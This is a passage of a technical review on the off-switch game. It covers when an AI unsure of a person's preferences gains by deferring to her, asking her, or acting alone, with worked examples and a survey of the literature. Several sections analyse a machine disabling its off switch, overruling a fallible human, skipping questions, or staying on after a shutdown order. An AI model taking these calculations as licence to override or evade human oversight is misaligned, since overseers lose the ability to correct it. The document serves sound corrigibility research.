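| Is it worth at least 40? | 20% | 10 | 0 |

The best question is whether the hotel is worth at least 0, and the value of asking it is 8, the same as the deference margin. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the best level to ask about is always one at which two strategies are equally good. When the choice is between a plan and doing nothing, that level is 0. So the most valuable question their program could ask Harriet is the one she answers in the off-switch game when she allows the plan or stops it.

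Their stopping rule also has a counterpart in the game. The expected loss from stopping is the average gap in value between the best strategy for this particular woman and the current recommendation. With one plan and the option of doing nothing, this is E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0), which is the deference margin. So the program would keep consulting Harriet only while the margin was above the threshold. In tests on the recorded preferences of 51 women, the program asked an average of about two to nine questions, depending on the threshold and the woman's age, although the model had 108 outcomes.

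The program was therefore unsure about the patient's preferences and chose whether to consult her. But it ended with a recommendation, and the calculation of her loss assumes that she follows it, although a real patient could refuse the test.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) pointed out a weakness in choosing questions one at a time. If no single answer could change the decision, the program will ask nothing, even when two answers together would change it. For example, one forecast that is right 65 per cent of the time was worthless to the photographer, because he would travel whatever the forecast was. But if he gets two independent forecasts of this quality and both are for rain, the chance of fine weather falls to 30 per cent and he should stay at home. The two forecasts together are worth about 2.8, but he will look at neither if he values them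 one at a time.

Boutilier's remedy was to plan the whole series of questions in advance by treating the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential choice in which part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function. The program can ask questions, which carry a penalty and may get wrong answers, or make a final decision, which ends the process. The off-switch game looks like a very small case of this, with two final decisions and a single question that carries no penalty and always gets a correct answer. However, Boutilier's program makes the final decision itself, and the user cannot block it.

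Boutilier also mentions that unknown preferences, unlike unknown weather, raise a problem of scale. Multiplying a utility function by ten does not change the preferences it describes, so a machine that averages over several possible utility functions may choose differently depending on how it scales them relative to one another. Houlding devotes a section to making the scales comparable. In the off-switch game, scaling affects the choice between acting and switching off, and the size of the deference margin. But it cannot make the margin negative if Harriet never errs. Rescaling a hypothesis does not change whether the plan is good or bad for her under that hypothesis, so max(U, 0) is still at least as large as both U and 0.

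### Act, ask or keep quiet

The closest precedent is LookOut, a scheduling assistant developed at Microsoft Research. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how LookOut read the user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then go ahead with an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. If it asked and she said "yes" or "sure", it drafted the appointment. If she said "go away" or just closed the message, LookOut disappeared. Her answer determined whether the action happened, so LookOut was deferring to her in the same sense as the machine in the off-switch game when it asked.

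LookOut chose whichever option had the highest expected utility. Suppose that a wanted appointment is worth 10 to the user and an unwanted one costs her 10. Asking distracts her, which costs 2 whatever she answers, and doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants the appointment, then

act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

ask: 10p − 2,

do nothing: 0.

The program should do nothing if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act without asking if p is above 0.8. Horvitz derives two such thresholds for general utilities, and LookOut let users set them directly.

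In the notation of the off-switch game, the good cases contribute G = 10p and the bad cases L = 10(1 − p). The deference margin is the smaller of the two, and LookOut should ask when the margin exceeds 2, the utility lost by asking. If asking lost no utility, the thresholds would move to 0 and 1, and LookOut should ask unless it was certain of the answer. This is the off-switch theorem for a plan with two possible values. Horvitz did not expect asking to have no penalty, and noted that asking before a wanted action typically has less value than performing it.

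Horvitz even recommends that designers include something like an off switch. A program that is unsure of its user's goals will sometimes misjudge when to help, so designers can make it more valuable by giving users an efficient way to stop it. But the designers decide whether to include this control. LookOut could not remove it, and Horvitz did not calculate whether LookOut would have gained by doing so.

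### Help that a person can ignore

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studies assistants that try to infer a person's goal, such as which folder she is looking for, from what she does. The assistant cannot observe the goal, but it shares her objective because the model counts every reward from her point of view. This model already has most of the structure of an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the main difference is that they treat the human as a player in a game and examine how the result changes with her way of choosing. Fern and colleagues take her behaviour as given, though the assistant may have to learn what it is.

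*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, had already described a simpler version of the model in 2010. In this version, the assistant offers help before each of the user's actions. If the help suits her goal, she accepts it and gets a bonus. Otherwise she carries on as she would have done and loses nothing. This resembles the bottom row of the off-switch game's payoff table, where the machine proposes a plan and Harriet gets either the benefit of a good plan or 0. There is no equivalent of the top row, where the machine acts without Harriet's permission. The assistant's help is assumed never to hurt the user, so there is no need to compare offering it with imposing it.

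### Delegating to an expert

Economists had studied that comparison for human managers and their subordinates. A manager may have the right to make a decision while a subordinate has the knowledge needed to make it well. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares asking the subordinate for advice with letting the subordinate decide. The manager does better by letting the subordinate decide, as long as the conflict between their interests is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

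In a standard example, the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the manager's loss is the square of the error. A manager who decides alone will choose 50 and lose 833 on average. The expert knows the right budget but always wants 10 more, so the manager's loss from delegating is exactly 100.

Advice is worth less than the expert's knowledge because the expert has a reason to exaggerate. If the manager believed exact figures, the expert would add 10 to each. At most, the expert can credibly report whether the right budget is below or above 30, and the manager then chooses 15 or 65. An expert who knows that the right budget is 30 wants 40, which is equally far from both. The expert therefore prefers 15 when the right budget is below 30 and 65 when it is above, and has no reason to lie. With this advice, the manager's average loss is 308, compared with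 833 without it, but that is still about three times the loss from delegating.

If the expert has no bias, advice and delegation work equally well. The expert can report the exact figure and the manager can believe it, so the loss is 0 either way. Delegation then becomes the decision problem of the previous section, and the gain from delegating is 833, the value of perfect information to a manager who would otherwise have chosen 50.

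Dessein's result about vetoes also depends on a conflict of interest. A manager who delegates but keeps the right to reject the expert's choice typically does worse than one who delegates completely, unless the conflict is extreme. With no conflict and a perfectly informed expert, the manager would never have a reason to use the veto. A later paper, *Informational control and organizational design*, reverses Dessein's ranking of delegation over advice when the manager can limit how precise the expert's information is, but that also matters only if their interests differ.

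In the off-switch game, the machine is in the manager's position, since it can act alone and Harriet knows more about what is good for her. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss economics, they reverse the roles, comparing Harriet to a company and the machine to its employee, because the machine is supposed to work for her. In economists' principal–agent models, the company has to design wages and other incentives for an employee with different interests. The off-switch game has no such built-in conflict. The danger arises because no one can write down in advance a reward that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this problem to the incomplete contracts that economists study.

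### The option to prevent a refusal

| Work | Whose preferences are uncertain? | Who decides whether to consult? | Can the person consulted stop the plan? | Can the other party act without her consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyert and DeGroot | The decision maker's own | Nobody, as there is only one person | – | – |
| Chajewska and colleagues | The patient's | The program | Outside the model | The program only recommends |
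| Boutilier | The user's | The program | No | Yes |
| Horvitz | The user's | The program | Yes | Yes, but it cannot remove her controls |
| Fern and colleagues | The person's | The assistant | She can ignore its help in the simpler version | Not in the simpler version |
| Dessein | Nobody's; the uncertainty is about the environment | The manager | Yes, if the manager delegates | Yes, by keeping control |
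| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The human's | The machine | Yes, if the machine waits | Yes, including by disabling the switch |

The literature on shutting machines down had developed separately. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Soares and his coauthors took a first step towards formalizing Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument about why machines would preserve themselves. None of the earlier works discussed here concludes that a machine unsure of a person's preferences has a positive incentive to preserve its off switch.

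The missing calculation is short. Suppose LookOut is 70 per cent sure that the user wants an appointment, asking is free, and it can also disable her "go away" command. If it disables the command and drafts the appointment anyway, the expected value to her is 20 × 0.7 − 10 = 4. If it leaves the command working and asks, the expected value is 10 × 0.7 = 7.

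## Is letting the human decide the same as learning from her?

Letting Harriet decide about the hotel differs from learning from her, because a machine that has handed over the decision can no longer book the hotel if she says no. Deferring brings information, as Neth points out, but it also removes an option. The classical theorem assumes the options stay the same.

If Harriet never errs, the machine loses nothing by giving up the option to overrule her. If she sometimes errs, that option may be valuable, and deferring can then be worse than acting without her.

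### The missing option

Let Y be the part of the booking's expected utility that comes from cases in which Harriet would say yes, and N the part from cases in which she would say no. A machine that books without asking gets both parts. A machine that defers gets only Y, because a refusal stops the booking. A machine that listens can choose again after each answer, so it keeps a part that is positive and replaces a negative one with 0:

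Act = Y + N,

Switch off = 0,

Defer = Y,

Listen = max(Y, 0) + max(N, 0).

By the classical theorem, listening is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. It is also worth at least as much as deferring, because a machine that listens can still do what Harriet says. But deferring and acting differ in value by N, which can be positive or negative, so the classical theorem does not rank one above the other.

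Deferring to Harriet is worth as much as listening to her when Y is not negative and N is not positive, because the machine then does best by following whichever ruling she gives. The same two conditions determine whether deferring is at least as good as deciding without her. Deferring matches or beats booking when N is not positive, and it matches or beats dropping the plan when Y is not negative. So in the off-switch game, a machine has reason to defer only if it would have followed her ruling anyway. In those cases, the deference margin equals the value of the information in her ruling.

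This equivalence depends on the machine having only two acts. In the first hotel example, where values range from −40 to 60, suppose the machine could also book a hostel that it knows is worth 5 to Harriet. If she never errs, deferring to her is worth 18, compared with 10 for booking the hotel outright. Hearing her answer but keeping the choice is worth 20, because the machine can book the hostel if she refuses the hotel.

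The off-switch game does not let the machine disable the switch, ask Harriet for her opinion and then decide. If it did, the machine would never expect to do worse this way than by waiting for her ruling. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, noting that a machine with other sources of information might disable its switch, consult those sources and then choose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition on their result, alongside the machine's uncertainty and the human's reliability. The off-switch theorem gives the machine a reason to consult Harriet before acting, but no reason to prefer her veto to her advice.

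### A two per cent chance of error

Neth's example uses the hotel that the machine is 90 per cent sure Harriet will like, with values spread evenly from −10 to 90. Suppose her ruling is misleading with probability ε, whether she likes the hotel or not. The machine might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants.

The good cases contribute G = 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and the bad cases L = 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the machine defers, it gets the good cases when she rules correctly and the bad ones when she doesn't:

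Defer = 40.5(1 − ε) − 0.5ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking without asking is worth 40, so deferring is worse once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

| Chance of a misleading ruling | Value of booking after a "no" | Deferring | Listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 1% | −0.8 | 40.09 | 40.09 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 39.68 | 40 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 38.45 | 40 |

In the row for 2 per cent, the machine would book the hotel whatever Harriet said. Listening is therefore worth 40, the same as not asking, and her answer is as useless to the machine as the 65 per cent forecast was to the photographer. Noise can reduce the gain from listening to zero but not below it, whereas it can make deferring worse than acting alone.

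The machine would overrule her even though she is probably right. At an error rate of 2 per cent, a refusal means an 84 per cent chance that she dislikes the hotel. But a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 to her on average, and one she likes is worth 45, so the 16 per cent chance that she likes it is enough to justify booking.

This machine satisfies every assumption of the classical theorem, so it would never give up anything to avoid hearing Harriet's opinion. It does have a reason to avoid being bound by that opinion. Neth argues separately that some machines might not value information at all.

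The threshold is so low because the stakes in this example are so lopsided. If she is equally likely to err in either direction, the margin in general is

Δ = min(G, L) − ε(G + L).

For the first hotel this is 8 − 26ε, so deferring is better until she errs about 31 per cent of the time. Neth claims more generally that, for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident machine will act without asking. The formula supports this, since L can be as small as we like compared with G.

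### Mistakes in close calls

Neth's Harriet is as likely to refuse a hotel worth 90 to her as one worth 1. Real people probably make more mistakes when little depends on the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of this kind, in which a *noisily rational* human allows a plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The number β measures how noisy her decisions are. She is perfectly rational when β is 0, and her choice is close to a coin toss when β is very large. With β = 5, she would refuse a hotel worth 5 to her about 27 per cent of the time, but one worth 45 about once in 8,000 times.

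This makes a large difference to Neth's example. With β = 5, Harriet decides wrongly about 6 per cent of the time, five times the limit calculated above. But deferring is worth about 40.2, more than booking outright, because most of her mistakes concern hotels she hardly cares about either way. Deferring stops being worthwhile only when she errs about 8 per cent of the time. Whether the machine should defer depends on how bad her mistakes are as well as how often she makes them.

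Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper covers erring humans more generally. If the machine's prior for U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

Here π′, the slope of π, is how fast the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better for her. A *correction* is a ruling that overrides what the machine would have done on its own, by stopping a plan with a positive mean or allowing one with a negative mean.

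The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions, which gives the value of deferring as

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

If μ is positive, the machine's alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the chance that she stops the plan. If μ is negative, the alternative is worth 0, and μE[π] is already −|μ| times the chance that she allows the plan. (The paper's proof sketch has these two cases the wrong way round, but its formula is correct.)

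As in the comparison with lightning, σ²E[π′] is the gain from her judging the plan on its merits, and |μ| Pr(correction) is the loss from equally frequent random overrides. The gain is large only if the machine is unsure about U and her approval depends strongly on U. If on average she is less likely to approve better plans, E[π′] is negative and deferring is never the best choice. If μ is exactly 0, any positive E[π′] makes deferring the best choice, because the machine has no preferred choice for her to override.

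Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car is nearly certain that it should keep driving safely to the school, so σ is small and μ is well above 0. The toddler would press the switch for reasons that have little to do with the driving, so π′ is close to 0. Deferring to the toddler would therefore gain almost nothing, and random stops would still cause a loss.

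A different model of error makes the tradeoff easy to calculate. Suppose that Harriet misjudges U by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation τ, and rules on her mistaken estimate. Write s for √(σ² + τ²). Then

Δ = (σ²/s)φ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

This is the decision analysts' formula when τ is 0. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives a more general version in which the value of doing nothing can also be uncertain. The table gives the margin for a plan with a mean of 1.

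| Machine's uncertainty σ | Harriet never errs | Her error τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.054 | −0.020 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.027 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

A machine with σ = 2 should defer to any of these humans, but a machine with σ = 0.5 should defer only to one who is almost infallible.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine saw 30 noisy choices by a human and then decided whether to act, defer or do nothing. Machines that kept track of their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred. A machine that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred, because it treated that estimate as certain. Without uncertainty about her utilities, deferring to a human who makes mistakes can only lower the machine's expected utility.

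A choice that looks like an error may not be one. A later paper by the same authors, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), considers a person who must choose between options she cannot compare. She may pick at random and reverse her choice the next time, so a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking of the options will conclude that she is unreliable. It would then defer to her less, although she has made no mistake.

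### Five numbers

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, by Tobias Wängberg and colleagues, drops the assumption of a normal prior and treats a human who makes mistakes as a rational player whose utilities are sometimes reversed. With only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as choosing correctly for somebody with the opposite preferences. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who minimizes her own utility is unrealistic. That objection would matter more if she had three options, but here the reversal only describes a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

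Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the machine's decision depends on just five numbers. They are the chance that the plan is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the chances that she rules correctly in each case. Acting beats deferring when the benefit she would lose through wrong refusals is greater than the harm she would prevent through right ones. In Neth's example, this means

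0.9 × ε × 45 > 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5,

which again gives a threshold of about 1.2 per cent. The inequality printed in the paper has a wrong sign and a wrong subscript, and taken literally it would mean that acting could never be better than deferring.

The five numbers are not always enough, although the paper presents them as a complete characterization. They are enough only if her chance of erring is unrelated to how much is at stake, among good plans and bad plans separately. A noisily rational human breaks this condition. In Neth's hotel example with β = 5, she wrongly refuses 3.9 per cent of the good hotels and wrongly accepts 28 per cent of the bad ones. Putting those averages into the formula gives deferring a value of 38.8, which would imply that the machine should book without asking. The true value is 40.2, so it should ask.

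### A robot that can disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares obeying orders with learning from them. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take some action, and the robot hears each order before choosing what to do. The robot's goal is to satisfy her preferences, but it doesn't know them, and she sometimes gives the wrong order. An obedient robot does whatever she says. The alternative robot estimates her preferences from all her orders so far, then takes the action that looks best for her.

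The second robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, on average, if its model of her is correct. As in the classical theorem, this is because it could always have followed the order. Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she is, every set of preferences that fits her past orders also makes her latest order the best action, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

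They simulated this with ten possible actions per round. Each action had ten features, much as a hotel has a price and a noise level, and the human's preferences were ten weights on those features. As the robot learned the weights, its advantage over an obedient robot grew and it obeyed less often. Eventually it followed her orders only when they were right. When the human was more erratic, the robot's long-run advantage was larger, but it learned more slowly because her orders were poorer evidence of her preferences.

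When the robot's model left out some features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Suppose Harriet cares about noise, but the machine's model leaves it out. If she turns down a cheap, central hotel above a nightclub, the machine can explain her refusal only as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, presumably because it had more ways to explain a surprising order, but it still did better than a robot that simply obeyed.

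Milli and colleagues also found advantages in a cruder method, in which the robot picks the weights that make her past orders most likely and ignores its prior. This robot follows her first order whenever any other robot that infers her preferences would. Misjudging how erratic she is doesn't change its actions, though it can change those of the theoretically best robot. The robot can also use this method to test for missing features. It obeys the first ten orders while checking what share of them it would have followed had each been her first. If that share is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them in the long run when none were.

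"Should Robots be Obedient?" recommends eventually building robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but making robots err on the side of obedience until then. This is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the robot's own expected utility, because a robot with a wrong model calculates that it does better to disobey. Its builders would make it more obedient because they doubt its model, so they have to design it either to share that doubt or to obey regardless.

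### Power of attorney

Philosophers have asked a similar question about when you should let an expert's opinions replace your own. An older answer, called Reflection, is that once you learn an expert's probability for something, you should adopt it. This fails when the expert doubts her own expertise. Learning that her opinions are the expert ones makes you certain of something she doubts, so you cannot simply copy her probabilities.

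Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that you defer to an expert when, whatever the decision, you would rather base it on her opinions than on your own. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. Under Total Trust, for any quantity and any threshold t, if you learn that her estimate is at least t, your own should be at least t, and if you learn that hers is at most t, yours should be at most t. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives a simpler proof of this second equivalence.

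This account fits the off-switch game well because it covers handing over decisions as well as hearing opinions. It also allows Harriet to be unsure of her own judgement. Suppose she allows a plan when her estimate of U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. If the machine totally trusts her, it expects the plan to be good for her when she allows it and bad, or at best neutral, when she stops it. Those are the two conditions under which deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off.

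But the game requires much less than Total Trust. The machine only has to trust Harriet about a single quantity, U, at a single threshold, 0. Suppose she always expects to like or dislike a hotel twice as much as she really will. For the first hotel, when her estimate is at least 50, its true value to her averages only 42.5, so the machine should not totally trust her. But she is never wrong about whether the hotel is better than nothing, so the deference margin is still 8 and the machine should let her veto the hotel. It should not let her choose between the hotel and a friend's flat that it knows is worth 50 to her, because she would pick the hotel too often, and letting her choose would be worth only 47.4.

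Dorst and colleagues discuss deferring to someone on some questions and not others. For example, you might trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about your old bananas. The off-switch result requires a very narrow trust of this kind. Their account makes this condition precise but can't guarantee that a machine will meet it, because trust depends on the machine's own probabilities as well as on how good Harriet's judgement is. In Neth's example, Harriet has an error rate of 2 per cent, and the machine does not trust her enough because it still expects the hotel to be worth 2.8 to her when she says no.

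### Should it always obey?

One reply to Neth is that nothing has gone wrong when a machine books the hotel against Harriet's stated wishes, because it is doing what its evidence suggests is best for her. A machine should not always obey someone who makes mistakes, as the example of the toddler in the car shows, and simulations by Milli and colleagues show how much value obedience can waste.

Neth accepts that the machine is behaving rationally, and that this looks acceptable if its prior is reasonable. But the proposal was a response to people's inability to write down an objective correctly. A machine that always deferred would let its builders avoid that problem. If whether it defers depends on its prior, they have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard.

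The two hotels show why the machine's prior matters so much when Harriet can make mistakes. Suppose her values really range from −40 to 60, but the machine wrongly believes that they range from −10 to 90. If she never makes mistakes, this false belief does no harm, because the machine asks her under either prior and she gets 18 on average. If she makes mistakes 2 per cent of the time, she would still get about 17.5 if the machine asked. But the machine calculates that it does better by not asking, so it books the hotel and she gets 10 on average. Her mistakes alone would lower her average by only about 0.5, but it falls by 8 because they lead the machine to act on its bad prior instead of asking her.

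Neth's comparison between specifying a prior and specifying an objective seems too pessimistic. To make the machine ask before acting, the builders need only a prior for which L/G is at least ε/(1 − ε), even if that prior is incorrect. With a 2 per cent error rate, the expected harm has to be at least a forty-ninth of the expected benefit. A prior can be wrong in many ways and still satisfy this condition, and builders can lean towards caution if they accept a somewhat less useful machine. It is harder to keep the condition satisfied as the machine learns and grows more confident.

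Builders might try to avoid the problem by making the machine certain that people never send misleading signals. Neth doubts this would work, because machines need an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks. For example, a machine certain that people never mislead each other would do badly at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate with and betray one another.

Neth also considers a case with higher stakes, borrowed from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the plan's good outcomes contribute 40 to its expected utility, and the machine sees a 1 per cent chance that people would hate the new sky. If it thinks the harm would then be 1,000, L is 10, and it will ask first unless people err more than 20 per cent of the time. If it thinks the harm would be only 50, L is 0.5, and it will go ahead without asking if people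 err more than 1.2 per cent of the time. High stakes therefore make a machine more willing to ask only if it already recognizes how high they are.

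## When would a machine prefer not to ask?

Even if Harriet makes no mistakes, a machine may have reasons not to ask her. The classical theorem assumes that the observation is free, and that the decision maker maximizes expected utility, has definite probabilities and is certain to revise them by Bayes' rule. If any of these assumptions fails, the decision maker may prefer not to observe. In some of these cases, but not all, a machine may also prefer not to defer.

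### The price of a question

Suppose that asking takes time and attention worth c to Harriet, whatever she answers. The machine counts her loss as its own, so, like LookOut, it asks only if the deference margin Δ exceeds c. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60 to her, c must be below 8. For Neth's hotel, worth between −10 and 90, c must be below 0.5.

Harriet is better off when the machine skips a question that costs more than Δ, provided its probabilities are right. If they are wrong, even a small cost can make it skip a question that would have helped her a lot. Suppose again that the machine believes the range is −10 to 90 when it is really −40 to 60. This mistake was harmless when questions were free and Harriet never erred. But if asking costs 1, the machine books without asking, and she gets 10 on average instead of the 17 she would have got if it had asked.

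Freedman and Gleave argue in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that the off-switch result depends on three assumptions: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, and asking for her feedback has no downside. When they drop any one of these assumptions, the machine sometimes fails to defer.

In an example with 100 rounds and two possible plans, the human responds to the machine's first proposal by ordering it to shut down. The machine learns that this plan is bad for her, but the other plan might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on despite the order and proposes that one. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "yes" and "shut down". If she could have said "wait" but orders a shutdown, the machine has no reason to stay on.

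In a long game, she may also have to judge plans with many steps, which she will get wrong more often than single actions. The machine can ask her about small steps instead, but then the number of questions grows with the length of the game. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. Suppose it takes 1,000 such steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing harm that reduces the payoff by 5. Asking before every step would prevent an average loss of 5 in total. But if each question reduces the payoff by 0.02, all the questions together would reduce it by 20. A reader commented on the post that small steps are not always easy to judge either, since nobody could tell what the individual bits sent over an internet connection would do.

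The claim that the machine always asks is "fragile," but the incentive to ask shrinks gradually as c rises, and a machine that doesn't ask need not resist being stopped. The off-switch game treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as one move, but they become separate moves when asking has a cost. If Harriet interrupts without being asked, the machine gets her ruling without taking up her time with a question. Freedman and Gleave note that their robot would still shut down if explicitly told to, and that the machines in their examples mostly pause or wait rather than carry out a rejected plan. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

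### Machines that dislike risk

Expected utility theory gives the worst outcome no more weight than its probability warrants. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, a reply to two critics, the philosopher Lara Buchak maintains that a rational person may give it more, and that the theory can't capture such a person's preferences.

In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain Buchak's alternative, *risk-weighted expected utility*, by rewriting the ordinary formula. The photographer's trip gives him at least −60, plus a 60 per cent chance of 160 more, so its expected utility is −60 + 0.6 × 160 = 36. Buchak's formula replaces the probability p of each improvement with r(p), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. With r(p) = p², a common example, 0.6 becomes 0.36. The trip is then worth −60 + 0.36 × 160 = −2.4, so a cautious photographer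 stays at home.

Now give him the forecast that is right 65 per cent of the time. After a forecast of fine weather, the chance of fine weather is 74 per cent. Going is then worth about 27 by his formula, so he goes, and after a forecast of rain he stays. Before he hears the forecast, this gives him a 39 per cent chance of 100, a 47 per cent chance of 0 and a 14 per cent chance of −60. He is sure of −60, has an 86 per cent chance of improving on that by 60, and has a 39 per cent chance of a further 100:

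−60 + 0.86² × 60 + 0.39² × 100 = −0.4.

Staying at home without a forecast is worth 0, so he would pay up to 0.4 to avoid hearing it.

| Forecast | Value to an expected-utility maximizer | Value to the cautious photographer |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0 | −4.7 |
| Right 65% of the time | 0 | −0.4 |
| Right 80% of the time | 7.2 | 13.8 |
| Always right | 24 | 36 |

Campbell-Moore and Salow report that Buchak traces the problem to the fact that evidence can be "instrumentally misleading", meaning that it leads someone to an act that turns out worse than what they would have done without it. Here, the evidence could lead the photographer to make a trip in the rain. Under expected utility, the chance that the evidence helps always makes up for this risk, but under Buchak's theory it may not. The problem would disappear if the photographer could commit in advance to staying at home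 whatever he heard.

Even perfectly accurate evidence can be unwelcome if it is incomplete. In Campbell-Moore and Salow's example, you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and can take $1,000 for certain or gamble. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the gamble is worth $990.10, so you take the certain $1,000. If you learned that your ticket was among the first 11, you would switch to the gamble. If you learned that it wasn't, both options would pay $1,000. Finding out whether your ticket is among the first 11 therefore gives you the same payoffs as the gamble, so you would pay up to $9.90 not to know.

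Schlee (1990), in *The Value of Information in Anticipated Utility Theory*, showed that perfect information never has negative value in the family of theories to which Buchak's belongs, although imperfect information can. *The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) extends the result about perfect information to any theory that meets a weak dominance condition, roughly that an option is acceptable if it is at least as good as its rival in every state.

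One of Neth's objections to the off-switch theorem is that a machine with Buchak's attitude to risk might not want to learn what people prefer. This objection doesn't apply when Harriet is infallible, because deferring to her is then at least as good in every state as acting or switching off, so even a cautious machine has no reason to avoid asking her.

If Harriet makes mistakes, caution can stop the machine from asking her, but it doesn't lead the machine to act alone. Suppose a plan is worth 100 to Harriet with probability 0.6 and −60 otherwise, and her rulings are right 65 per cent of the time. These are the numbers from the photographer example, so the cautious machine values deferring at −0.4 and switches itself off without consulting her. An ordinary machine values acting at 36 and deferring at 30.6, so it goes ahead with the plan.

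More generally, deferring replaces some of the bad outcomes of acting, and some of the good ones, with 0. A machine with r(p) = p² gives the bad ones more weight than an ordinary machine with the same beliefs would, so it prefers deferring to acting whenever the ordinary machine does. This assumes that doing nothing is safe. If doing nothing is itself a gamble, as it may be with the climate, a cautious machine can't count it as 0, and caution might favour acting.

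### Machines without exact probabilities

A machine may have too little evidence to settle on a single probability. One proposal is to give it a set of probabilities and revise each by Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that someone with such a set is sometimes better off ignoring even relevant information.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns, which builds on work that includes a 2008 paper by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld. Each urn holds ten marbles, and ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but you have no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn, and you can bet on drawing a black marble from it, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if you are wrong. The chance of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1.

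If somebody tells you which urn the coin picked, your probability of black spreads out to cover everything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold any number of black marbles. This spreading is called *dilation*, and it means the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. Suppose you follow gamma-maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility. You will then refuse the bet and get 0, so beforehand you would pay anything less than 1 not to learn which urn it was.

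Harriet's assistant could face the same problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Harriet or her sister will travel, and the machine knows that a hotel is worth 3 to one of them and −1 to the other, but not which. Booking then has an expected value of 1. If the machine finds out who is travelling and follows gamma-maximin, it will drop the booking, so it would rather not find out. It still has good reason to ask the traveller whether she wants the hotel, because if she answers correctly, deferring to her is worth 1.5 on every probability in the set. Dilation can therefore make a machine avoid some information, but not a reliable answer about whether the person wants what it plans to do.

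Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule for using sets of probabilities, which excludes only options that are clearly worse than another. They prove that this rule never requires a machine to pay to avoid evidence, though it allows the machine to do so. This would only partly reassure a designer who wants a guarantee, since the machine might still pay.

### Machines that doubt their own reasoning

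A machine that maximizes expected utility with exact probabilities can still have reason to avoid free information. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that this can happen to any agent that isn't certain it will conditionalize on what it learns, even if it always does.

In one example, Ann can watch the first toss of a coin before betting on the second. She doesn't know how the coin is biased, and thinks that if the first toss is heads, the second will be heads with probability 2/3. A modest bet on heads, which wins or loses 1, would then be worth 1/3. A reckless bet, which wins 2 or loses 10, would be worth −2. Ann fears that she will read too much into the first toss, become more than 90 per cent sure of another head and take the reckless bet. (Neth sets her confidence at exactly 90 per cent, but at that level the two bets tie.) If the chance of this is ε, watching is worth

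(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

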